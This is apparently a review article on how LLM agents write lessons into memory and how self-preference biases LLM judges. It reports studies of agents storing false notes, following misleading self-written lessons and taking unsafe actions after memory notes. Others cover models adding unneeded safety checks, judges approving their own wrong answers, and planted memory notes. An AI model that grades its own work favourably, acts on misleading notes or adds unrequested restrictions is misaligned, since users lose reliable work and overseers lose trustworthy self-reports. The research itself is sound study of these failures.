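# How a language model's trained priors shape the lessons it writes into memory

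## How agents write notes to themselves

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. An agent is a program built around such a model. It gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running code or opening a web page, and returns the outcome as more text. An episode is one run of a task, including the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any result returned at the end.

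An episode does not change the model's weights, so apart from chance in the sampling of words, only the text in its prompt can make it behave differently in the next one. Developers could retrain the model on its own experience, but that takes a great deal of computation. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes another obstacle to retraining, which is that the companies behind the strongest models of the time sold access to them but kept the weights private. Many agents therefore learn by writing. After an episode, the model writes a note about what happened, and the program saves it in a memory store outside the weights and copies it into a later prompt. The general advice in a note, such as to check that a list has a next element before reading it, is its lesson.

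The model that acted in an episode usually also writes the note about it, so it is unclear how much of the note comes from the episode. The note may contain something the model could not have known beforehand, or it may state what the model would have concluded anyway.

### One cycle of Reflexion

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) lists Reflexion among three foundational systems for agent memory. The system, described in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), has three components. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes a critique from the score and the record of the attempt. The Actor and the Self-Reflection model are language models. The Evaluator can be a language model, a hand-written rule, or a comparison with the known answer.

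*SYMPHONY* (2026) describes a planning system in which several language models work on one problem. In a small coding task from the paper, for example, the agent must write a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit, and returns the longest unbroken run of numbers whose sum does not exceed the limit. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a limit of 8, the answer is 1, 2, 3. The critique below comes from the same paper and serves the same purpose as a note in Reflexion.

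The cycle begins with an attempt. Here the program kept a window over the list and widened it to the right while the sum stayed within the limit.

Reflexion's coding agent has no access to the benchmark's official tests while it works, so the language model writes its own tests, and the program runs up to six of them to get a result. In the SYMPHONY example, the function crashed on four of seven tests.

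The model now writes its critique, which begins, "The implementation failed 4 out of the 7 test cases due to an IndexError", the error Python raises when a program reads past the end of a list. The model traces the crash to a loop that uses a position called "right" without checking that it is still inside the list. The critique ends with a remedy, "we need to add a bounds check for the right variable", and a corrected line of code.

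In Reflexion, the program appends this text to the memory store, which holds one to three notes. For coding it holds only one, so each new note replaces the last. The prompt for the next attempt contains the earlier function, the test results, the note and an instruction to write an improved version. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the agent runs out of attempts.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the method solved 91 per cent, against 80 per cent for GPT-4 on its own. Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the cycle separately on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, of which GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent. Adding tests left the score at 60 per cent, and adding both tests and written critiques raised it to 68. Adding critiques without tests lowered it to 52, because the agent had no way to detect that a program was already correct and kept editing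 it. The critiques did contribute something in this experiment, though the eight-point gain amounts to four problems.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses the loop for household devices. The memory holds up to three notes and discards the oldest first.

### What later designs changed

A Reflexion note concerns one task and helps with another try at the same task. Later systems loosened that tie.

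*Generative Agents* (2023) simulates characters living in a small town, with no task to fail. Each character accumulates a stream of observations, and the language model rates each one's importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of the latest events total more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the model generates questions about recent experience, retrieves entries relevant to them, and writes conclusions that cite those entries. If a character named Klaus spends many hours on a research project, for example, the model can write that he is passionate about research. These conclusions join the stream, so some later conclusions rest partly on earlier ones.

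ExpeL carries rules from task to task. Its agent first works through a set of training tasks with Reflexion's retry loop and records its attempts. The model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or reads several successes on different tasks, and edits a shared list of rules. It can add a rule, rewrite one, or vote for or against one. A new rule starts with a count of two. Rewriting it or voting for it raises the count, voting against it lowers the count, and the rule is removed when the count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues introduced the counts because even a successful attempt can be a poor one and suggest a misleading rule. Yet they instruct the model to vote against a rule if it contradicts or duplicates others on the list, and don't mention rules that the new evidence contradicts.

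In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes notes after both successes and failures, with separate instructions for recording strategies worth repeating and pitfalls to avoid. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, without access to the correct answer. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a body. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the notes raised the success rate of three models by between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points over the same models without memory. Notes that merely reminded the models of what they already knew could also have produced this gain.

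Some agents decide for themselves when to write to memory. MemGPT, a 2023 system, gives the model commands to append to its memory and search it, which the model can choose to call at any point in its work. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, many other designs have since adopted the principle that an agent manages its own memory, including the memory files of current coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md.

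### Writing, managing and reading

For all their differences, these systems share a structure. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and puts it in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent has an input x, such as a user's message, and some goals g. The read step R selects the text in the memory store M that is relevant to the input. The policy π, in practice the language model with its prompt, produces an action a. U both writes to the store and manages it. It takes the old store, the input, the action, the environment's response o and any reward r, and returns a new store. Managing can mean summarising notes, merging duplicates, resolving contradictions or deleting notes.

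| Design | When the model writes | What happens to old notes | How notes reach the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues | After a failed attempt | The oldest drop out beyond one to three | All that remain |
| *Generative Agents* | When summed importance passes 150 | They stay in the stream | By recency, importance and relevance |
| ExpeL, Zhao and colleagues | After the training tasks | The model rewrites them and votes on them | The full list of rules |
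| ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues | After every task | They stay, and new ones join them | Those most similar to the new task |

In the agents discussed here, M changes from one episode to the next, but the weights inside π do not. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the store as an outside repository that connects the frozen knowledge in the weights with a changing environment. U is rarely neutral, because in each design in the table it calls a language model to write the notes, usually the same model that acted. The fixed weights therefore influence both how the agent acts and what it decides to remember about acting. Du adds that what an agent stores shapes its later decisions, which then shape what it stores, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

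### What a trained prior is, and where it can enter

A trained prior is what a model's weights incline it to believe, prefer or infer before it sees the evidence in a given episode. Such a prior can be a factual belief, as in a transcript published by Shinn and colleagues of an agent playing a text-based household game. The agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Before opening anything, the model writes that "A mug is more likely to appear in drawer" and lists the room's six drawers ahead of its two desks. It searches the drawers first, but the mug is on a desk. Nothing in the room's description suggested that the mug would be in a drawer, so the model's expectation came from its training.

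A prior can also be a habit of inference, such as attributing every out-of-range error to a missing bounds check, or a preference between outcomes. If a model consistently leaves a task unfinished and reports it rather than submitting a guess, without being instructed to, in a note or elsewhere, that preference is a weight-level value.

These priors are often sound. Most misplaced objects are in likely places, and many index errors come from a missing check. Memory becomes unreliable when an episode is an exception and the agent doesn't record that in its note, which can happen at several points in the cycle.

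A model's priors can affect its verdict on its own attempt. When a model writes its own tests, they reflect its reading of the task, so a misreading can appear in both the program and the tests. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 16.3 per cent of the Reflexion programs that passed all their self-written tests were wrong, against 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. Reflexion stopped revising these programs once they passed. Shinn and colleagues say this difference explains why Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 on MBPP in Python, 77.1 per cent against 80.1. It cannot be the whole explanation, since false passes were about as common on the Rust version of MBPP, where Reflexion still improved the score from 71 to 75 per cent. ReasoningBank also relies on a model's verdict, so similar errors can enter there. A fixed rule leaves less room for the model's own reading. In the household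 game, one version of Reflexion called for a critique whenever the agent took more than 30 actions or repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles.

Once the agent knows that it failed, it has to find the reason, which a bare verdict of failure seldom contains. In the number-list problem, the critique named a missing bounds check. At another step of the same problem, a second model in the SYMPHONY assembly wrote that a sliding window cannot work with negative numbers, and changed the method. The second diagnosis goes deeper, because a bounds check would stop the crashes but the window would still give wrong answers. For example, take the list 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 with a limit of 2. The whole list sums to 0 and is therefore the right answer, but a window that starts at the first number stops before it reaches the 3.

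In the household record, the agent picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and twice tried to use a lamp that was not there. It wrote in its note, "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug," and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. The agent had blamed the order of its search, but it only needed to know where the lamp was. A note can therefore be useful even when its lesson is mistaken, if it also records a correct fact. One transcript cannot establish whether the model's training had predisposed it to blame the order.

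The model must also choose how broadly to state a lesson. "Go to desk 1" applies to one room. The crash in the number-list program could support advice about one loop, all loops, or all problems that involve negative numbers, and the episode alone doesn't show which is right. To generalise, the model has to estimate how closely other tasks resemble this one, and much of that estimate comes from training. ExpeL's prompt encourages broad rules by requiring them to be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE" and forbidding any mention of the trials behind them. A later reader, human or machine, cannot tell from the wording of such a rule whether it rests on a dozen episodes or one.

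Finally, an agent may write no note at all. Reflexion writes nothing after an attempt that passes. In the simulated town, how often the model reflects depends on its own importance ratings. About fifteen events rated 10 trigger a round of reflection, compared with about seventy-five events rated 2. If the model's weights incline it to rate some kind of event as trivial, it will draw conclusions about those events late, or the events will have to compete with higher-rated ones for a place in its conclusions. Memory tools leave the decision entirely to the agent, which may never call the command to save an episode it considers ordinary.

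## What it means for a note to repeat what the weights already favour

An echo is a lesson that follows the model's trained prior and would have been much the same even if the evidence had been different. A revision is a lesson that departs from that prior because of the evidence in the episode. Both definitions depend on what the model would have written after a different episode, so nobody can classify a note just by reading it.

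Suppose an agent finds a mug in a drawer and writes, "Look for small objects in drawers first," which agrees with its prior. The lesson is an echo if the agent would have written the same thing after finding the mug on a desk. Otherwise, the lesson depended on the evidence, which happened to confirm the prior, so it is neither an echo nor a revision. A lesson that departs from the prior for some reason other than the evidence, such as chance in the sampling of words, is not a revision either.

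*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) gives an example that looks like a revision. The paper describes a system in which a model reviews its own solution before seeing the grade and writes a lesson afterwards. One sample problem asks whether the sum of a/(1+a) over n numbers whose product is 1 is always at most n/2. The model judged that it had proved this, with a confidence of 0.85, but the solution was graded incorrect. In its lesson, the model wrote that it had assumed symmetry "when nothing guarantees it" and should state a lower confidence the next time a proof relies on that assumption. The lesson contradicts the earlier review, which shows what the model favoured before it saw the grade.

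A revision can still be partly wrong. The same lesson claims that the inequality already fails for two numbers, but when two numbers have a product of 1, the sum is always exactly 1, which is the limit. The inequality first fails with three numbers. For example, 10, 10 and 0.01 give about 1.83, which is above the limit of 1.5.

### False notes, planted notes and users' requests

Whether a note echoes the weights is a separate question from whether it is false. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of Reflexion agents in a simulated household. One agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but wrote fourteen notes about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, a false statement in a single output, because the agent stored the falsehood and acted on it in trial after trial. This persistence doesn't make the notes echoes,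 because once the first note is in the prompt, the model can copy the tomato from there, whether or not its weights favour tomatoes.

Planted notes, which someone other than the agent puts into the memory store, can be used to test how an agent reads its memory but not how it writes to it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave eleven models a set of recurring tasks, each with two tools, one more reliable than the other. In one condition, the memory contained a bare order to call the worse tool first. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers. But when Kimi K3 read a lesson it had written after a chance failure of the better tool, it chose the worse tool in 32 of 256 cases. Evidently, a model that resists planted notes may still follow a misleading note it wrote itself.

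Training inclines models to comply with users, but a note that records a user's instruction need not repeat what the weights already favour. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents wrote this down as a preference. Without such notes, most of the models almost always checked before risky actions, so the advice came from the user rather than the weights. A user who asked for more checks would presumably have got the opposite note. However, 93 per cent of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction on a five-level scale of scope, and this widening could be a trained habit.

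### Favoured conclusions and favoured habits of inference

In the simplest case, a note repeats a conclusion the weights already favour. A model whose training links index errors to missing bounds checks can write "add a bounds check" before it is given any program.

A model can also reach a new conclusion through a step it would apply to almost any episode. For *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 accounts of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or from bad settings. They had models judge each account twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside auditor. In 29 of the 100 cases involving a person and an agent, the small model Qwen3-4B blamed outside circumstances when judging as the actor but blamed the agent when judging as the auditor. If that model kept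 a memory store, its notes could look varied, with one blaming a slow server, another a vague request and a third poor data. Each note would contain details that nobody could have known beforehand, yet all of them would shift the blame to outside circumstances.

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes add an unneeded safety check when a harmless pattern resembles a familiar rule. The researchers gave models the logs of a simple board game and asked which safety checks to add to the program around the playing agent. Every move was tagged as legal. In some games a square repeated, which was allowed but resembled something that the repetition rules of familiar games restrict. Given these logs, the models added a check against a "special-rule violation" in 15 of 60 runs. They never added it when the logs had no pattern, or in 180 runs with three other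 patterns that resemble no familiar rule. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the habit is far from universal.

The proposed check varied with the logs, so in a loose sense it depended on evidence. But the repeated square was irrelevant to whether anything had gone wrong, and the tags, which were relevant, were the same throughout. So for a habit of inference, the phrase "had the evidence been different" in the definition of an echo has to refer to evidence that bears on the conclusion.

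### Why an echo can be correct

A good prior should outweigh weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's experience of code justifies odds of 9 to 1 that an index error comes from a missing check rather than a wrong method. The model then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the method is wrong as it is if a check is missing. The odds fall to 3 to 1, which still gives the missing check a probability of 75 per cent, so the model is right to blame it again. Had the result been thirty times as likely, the odds would be 3 to 10 and the probability about 23 per cent. A note that still blamed the missing check would be unjustified, because the model would have given the evidence too little weight.

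One lesson in Nakayashiki's study is plausibly a correct echo of the model's prior. The log for a shipping task listed 210 successes in 240 runs for one tool and 145 in 240 for the other. Then the better tool failed. In its lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance" and advised staying with the tool. The failure lowers the tool's success rate only from 87.5 to 87.1 per cent, so the advice should be the same as after a success. The lesson relies on the log to identify the better tool and echoes the prior only in how it treats the latest outcome.

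Other models responded too strongly. After a similar failure in a backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max advised falling back to the other tool, and a later session of the model followed that advice and started with the worse one. So a lesson that changes with the evidence is not automatically better than one that doesn't. Whether a response is too strong also depends on what the agent knows. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, switching was clearly a mistake. Without that statement, a recent failure might indicate a fault that was still there, and Nakayashiki counts a switch only as a deviation from the log.

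### Three tests

The most direct test is to change the evidence while keeping the same model as the writer. Nakayashiki scripted four earlier runs for each of 256 tasks, one for each combination of tool choice (better or worse) and outcome (success or failure). For a given choice, the scripts differed only in the outcome. Each model wrote lessons from these runs. A fresh session of the same model then read one lesson, together with the full log and the last result, and picked a tool. The outcome clearly affected the notes. When the better tool had just failed, readers picked the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of cases if their lesson came from that failure, and in 0.4 per cent if it came from a success.

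Some of that effect may come from the prompt. Nakayashiki used ReasoningBank's instructions, and the instruction for failures tells the model to think about why the attempt failed. When a single instruction covered both outcomes and explicitly allowed the model to recommend no change, the figure dropped to 3.1 per cent. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the evidence should therefore keep the writing instruction the same.

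It also matters whether the experimenter compares the lessons or the behaviour that follows. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, replaced agents' summarised lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless characters, and on most tasks performance hardly changed. Tampering with full transcripts of earlier runs usually lowered performance. An agent that ignores its lessons will behave the same way whatever they contain, so unchanged behaviour does not show that the lessons only repeated what the weights already favoured.

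Another test is to have two models write lessons from the same transcript. If the lessons are opposite, the difference must come from the models or from chance. Existing comparisons change more than the writer. In 16 of the household tasks that Dixit and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 121 notes and never named the object it was supposed to handle, whereas GPT-4o mini named it every time. But GPT-4o mini also carried out the tasks, so it was writing about different runs. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a separate model write the lessons, and 5 per cent of them endorsed a mistake made during the task, compared with 22 per cent when the acting agent wrote its own. Their procedure also compared four runs instead of one and let two reviewers veto each lesson, and any of these changes could have lowered the rate. Even a test that changed only the writer could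 miss a prior that both models share, because models trained on similar text may agree for reasons unrelated to the episode.

The remaining test compares the note with the lesson the model gives when it sees no episode. The experimenter describes the kind of task, asks for advice several times, and treats the answers as a baseline. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, supply a measure for comparisons of this type, which they call the persuasion score:

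ψ(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

Here q is a question, c is a text placed before it, and the sum runs over the possible answers a. The score is zero if the text leaves the answers' probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they shift. For notes, q is the request for advice, c is the episode and a is the lesson. If a model writes "ask first" with probability 0.8 when it has seen no episode, an episode that raises this to 0.9 scores about 0.04, and one that lowers it to 0.2 scores about 0.83.

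In one model that Du and colleagues examined closely, context influenced answers less when the people or places in question were more familiar from the training data. If lessons behave similarly, notes about familiar kinds of task should more often repeat what the weights already favour. The score measures movement in any direction, including the wrong one. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a related score that measures movement towards a chosen target, which could be the lesson that the evidence supports.

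A note that matches the baseline did not necessarily come from the model's priors, since the evidence may have confirmed what the model already thought. The comparison also misses habits of inference. For example, a model that tends to blame circumstances for its failures can blame a slow server only after it sees an episode that contains one, so the resulting note may not match the baseline even though the habit shaped it.

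### A worked example

The table below varies both the evidence and the model that writes the lesson, using invented numbers. Two models read episodes about an agent that either did or did not consult its user before acting. Asking first proved useful in some episodes and pointless in others. Each of the four cells gives the probability that the model writes "ask first" as its lesson.

| Case | Writer | Evidence for asking first | Evidence against |
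|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly echo | Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mostly echo | Model B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Mostly evidence | Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mostly evidence | Model B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In the upper case, replacing model B with model A raises the probability by 0.6 whichever way the evidence points, while reversing the evidence changes it by only 0.1 for either model. Knowing which model wrote the lesson therefore predicts it much better than knowing what happened, so the notes mostly echo what the weights already favour. In the lower case, reversing the evidence changes the probability by 0.7, while switching models changes it by only 0.1.

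These differences depend on what the experimenter chose to compare. Two nearly identical models would differ little even if neither learned anything, and weak evidence should have a small effect. The table is informative only if the evidence is strong enough that a sensible writer would change its advice.

Averages can also hide differences between models. If model A writes "ask first" with probability 0.9 whatever happens, while model B goes from 0.9 to 0.1 when the evidence reverses, the writer and the evidence each make an average difference of 0.4, even though A only repeats what its weights favour and B responds strongly to the evidence. In Nakayashiki's results, the effect of a chance failure, as carried by the lesson, averaged 11 percentage points across the eleven models, but it was 35 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

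### The argument that notes mostly repeat

The case for repetition has six premises:

1. A model that writes notes judges its own conduct favourably.
2. Without outside help, it misses its own errors.
3. The feedback that agents usually receive is too coarse to correct it.
4. Its lessons therefore follow its trained prior more than the episode.
5. Rereading and rewriting the notes do not remove the prior.
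6. Lessons about values behave like lessons about facts.

Hence the notes that agents store mostly echo their weight-level values.

Premises 1 to 3 give reasons to expect premise 4, but an experimenter can also test premise 4 directly by changing the evidence. If it fails that test, the argument fails, however biased the models are. Premise 4 could still be true if premise 1 were false. In the cases involving a person and an agent, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 94 times out of 100 in both roles that Li and colleagues assigned. That is hardly favourable self-judgement, but a model that blames itself whatever happened would also be following a prior.

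Premise 1 would be false if models judged the same record equally severely whether it was their own or another's. Such comparisons need careful controls. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes agents arranged in a chain and divided among several companies. In one setting, GPT agents correctly traced a fault 13 per cent of the time when it lay in their own company and 44 per cent when it lay in another. The gap disappeared once the comparison controlled for each agent's distance from where the fault entered, so it does not show self-protection. A real bias may also be small. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the gap between self-credit and self-blame was narrower in simulated agents than in people.

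Refuting premise 2 would require a model to find its own errors without new information, about as often as it finds the same errors in work it didn't produce. A general admission of fault would not be enough, because a useful lesson has to identify the cause. Premise 3 fails if a model can work out what went wrong from a bare pass or fail, or if most agents in practice receive more detailed feedback, such as error messages or a person's corrections.

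The lower pattern in the table would count decisively against premise 4 if it appeared with strong evidence and several different writers. Liang and colleagues have already shown that an agent can write notes that lead it to depart from a default. Two Claude models took unsafe actions in 35 to 81 per cent of runs with notes in memory, but almost never without them. However, those notes followed an explicit request, and premise 4 also covers lessons that an agent must draw from outcomes.

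Premise 5 would be wrong if models with different priors converged on the same lesson after several rounds of the same evidence, or if repeated rewriting removed lessons that the evidence does not support. An experimenter would have to check that the models agreed because of the evidence rather than because they copied the same earlier notes.

Premise 6 would be false if evidence changed a model's lessons about tools but not its lessons about honesty or caution, or the reverse. Testing this is difficult because it is unclear what counts as evidence about a value. Seeing a mug on a desk counts against the belief that mugs are in drawers, but a preference for reporting an unfinished task over submitting a guess can't be refuted by observation in quite the same way. A person's correction could count as evidence, but a note that records it may show only that the model defers to users.

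## How models judge their own work

Premise 1 is that a model that writes notes judges its own conduct favourably. Most of the evidence comes from a related task, in which a language model chooses the better of two chatbot answers. Developers often compare chatbots this way because human judges are slow and expensive. Sometimes the judging model wrote one of the answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answer above an equally good one from another source. An agent that grades its own episode does a similar job, though it usually sees only one attempt and knows that the attempt is its own.

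### Recognising and preferring

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles, each with a human-written summary, from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise them too. To measure self-recognition, they showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. To measure self-preference, they asked which was better. They asked each question twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, because the order often affected the answer. Llama 2 reversed its preference 89 per cent of the time when the order changed, and even GPT-4 did so 25 per cent of the time.

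GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its own summaries only from those written by people. All three models tested preferred their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the alternative.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further, or fine-tuned them, on pairs of summaries with the right answer about authorship, to change how well the models recognised their own writing. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90 per cent of the time, and their preference for those summaries had risen roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers also attached authorship labels to the summaries and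 sometimes swapped them. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that recognition causes preference. They did not check which summaries were better, but they argue indirectly that quality can't explain all of the preference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's for 70 per cent of articles, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own for 60 per cent. Then for at least 30 per cent of the articles, each model prefers its own, and they can't both be right. The scores they measured also added up to more than 100 per cent. But two judges with different tastes in summaries would disagree in this way even if neither recognised its own.

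### The pull of familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each successive word probable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words (strictly, word pieces) and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. If every word had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, and if every probability were one half, it would be 2. A model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity when the same model scores it.

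Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between replies from two chatbots. When people had preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5 per cent. When people had preferred the other reply, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 42.5 per cent. They measure self-preference as the difference between these rates, which was 0.52 for GPT-4. Three of the eight models tested had negative values, meaning they undervalued their own replies.

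To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Most of the six models they could examine voted more often for the reply with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the models treated their own replies and other models' replies about equally. The researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

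Later results suggest that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treated their own and other models' outputs within the most familiar quarter of the texts. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Judges also favoured their own code more when they identified it as theirs, with a ratio of 1.88.

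The familiarity account applies more directly to an agent's notes. A model assigns high probability to conclusions that match its trained prior, so if it trusts familiar text, it would tend to approve lessons that state those conclusions, even if another model wrote them. But perplexity depends on both wording and content, so a judge could prefer familiar phrasing and still accept an unfamiliar conclusion. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which includes an overview of this research, describes self-preference as largely a matter of style.

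### When a model is right to prefer itself

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. If GPT-4 solves more problems than its rival, an impartial judge would also choose GPT-4's answers more often. On open-ended tasks, researchers can use outside judges to estimate how much of the preference is deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by subtracting a reference judgment of each answer from the score given by the model that wrote the answer.

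Tasks with checkable answers allow a cleaner separation. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short programs. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and computed two figures for each judge:

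justified share = votes for its own correct answer / all votes for its own answer

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answer / all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

On the maths problems, about 97 per cent of the votes that Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model, gave itself were justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still voted for itself 86 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent on the factual questions. In general, the better a model was at a task, the more often it voted for itself when it was wrong.

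These figures are compatible because strong models make few mistakes. A model might be right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and vote for itself in 94 of those 96 and in three of the four where it is wrong. Then 94 of its 97 votes for itself, or 97 per cent, are justified, but it has also voted for itself in 75 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. This would hardly affect a benchmark that ranks models, but it would matter more for an agent that learns from experience, which most needs an accurate verdict on the episodes that went wrong.

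### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring itself. A model that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to recognise the right answer, in which case it would choose badly no matter who wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supply the missing comparison. Whenever a judge had answered a question wrongly, they looked for another model that had also failed on it, put that model's answer in place of the judge's own, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is then

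Δ = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the right one. If a judge backs its own error with probability 0.6 and another model's error with probability 0.5, only 0.1 is self-preference. The remaining 0.5 reflects how badly it judges that question in general.

They applied this to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the old methods measured disappeared, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. When they repeated the summary experiment, the self-preference became negative. GPT-4 gave its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries an average of 49 per cent, 18 percentage points less than it gave inferior summaries by other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this reversal depends on another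 model's judgment.

The self-preference that remained after correction was concentrated in particular models. On the factual questions, the corrected figure for the Qwen2.5 family rose with size, from 2.8 percentage points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest. The estimate for the largest model is rough because it made only 50 errors on those questions. Roytburg and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from having the judge reason in writing before it votes, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models when they did so. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that such reasoning lowered the harmful rate.

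A wrongly approved episode does the same damage to a memory store whether the model favoured its own work or lacked the knowledge to spot the mistake. The cause matters for the argument because premise 1 is about favouritism, and a model that would approve anybody's mistake supports premise 2 instead. It also matters for the remedy, because an unrelated judge would correct favouritism but would not help if it lacked the same knowledge.

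### Differences between models, and the effect of a label

Studies of newer models differ on the size of the bias and even its direction. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* describes an experiment with 20 judges and pairs of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own output and nine favoured the other model's. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds that judges that can tell good answers from bad ones may be biased for or against their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. The result also depends on the measure, since the judge that scored its own answers most harshly relative to the panel still ranked them above 93.7 per cent of competitors.

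*K-Bench* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation, because its judges scored whole runs of agents working on scientific requests. To estimate a judge's self-preference, the researchers calculated the gap between its score for itself and its scores for other models, then subtracted the corresponding gap in the other judges' scores. Self-preference was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the distance between the top two models on the leaderboard, and 0.11 for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strictest judge on the panel, so a strict judge can still prefer its own work.

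In most of these experiments the judge did not know who had written what, but an agent usually does. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of knowing the author separately from the effect of style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that no model wrote any text for the others to recognise, and then rated the selections on a scale from 1 to 7.

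Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. The average advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that had each given at least 81 per cent of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. The researchers then added labels, some of them false, that read either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

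So premise 1 has some support, though less than early studies suggested. Certain large models favour their own mistakes, and simply telling a model that the work is its own modestly raises the scores it gives, in every model that Chae and colleagues tested. But those models rated sets of story elements, which have no correct answer. It is less clear whether the label would have the same effect on an episode that ended in a visible failure, such as a program that crashed.

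### From a verdict to a stored score

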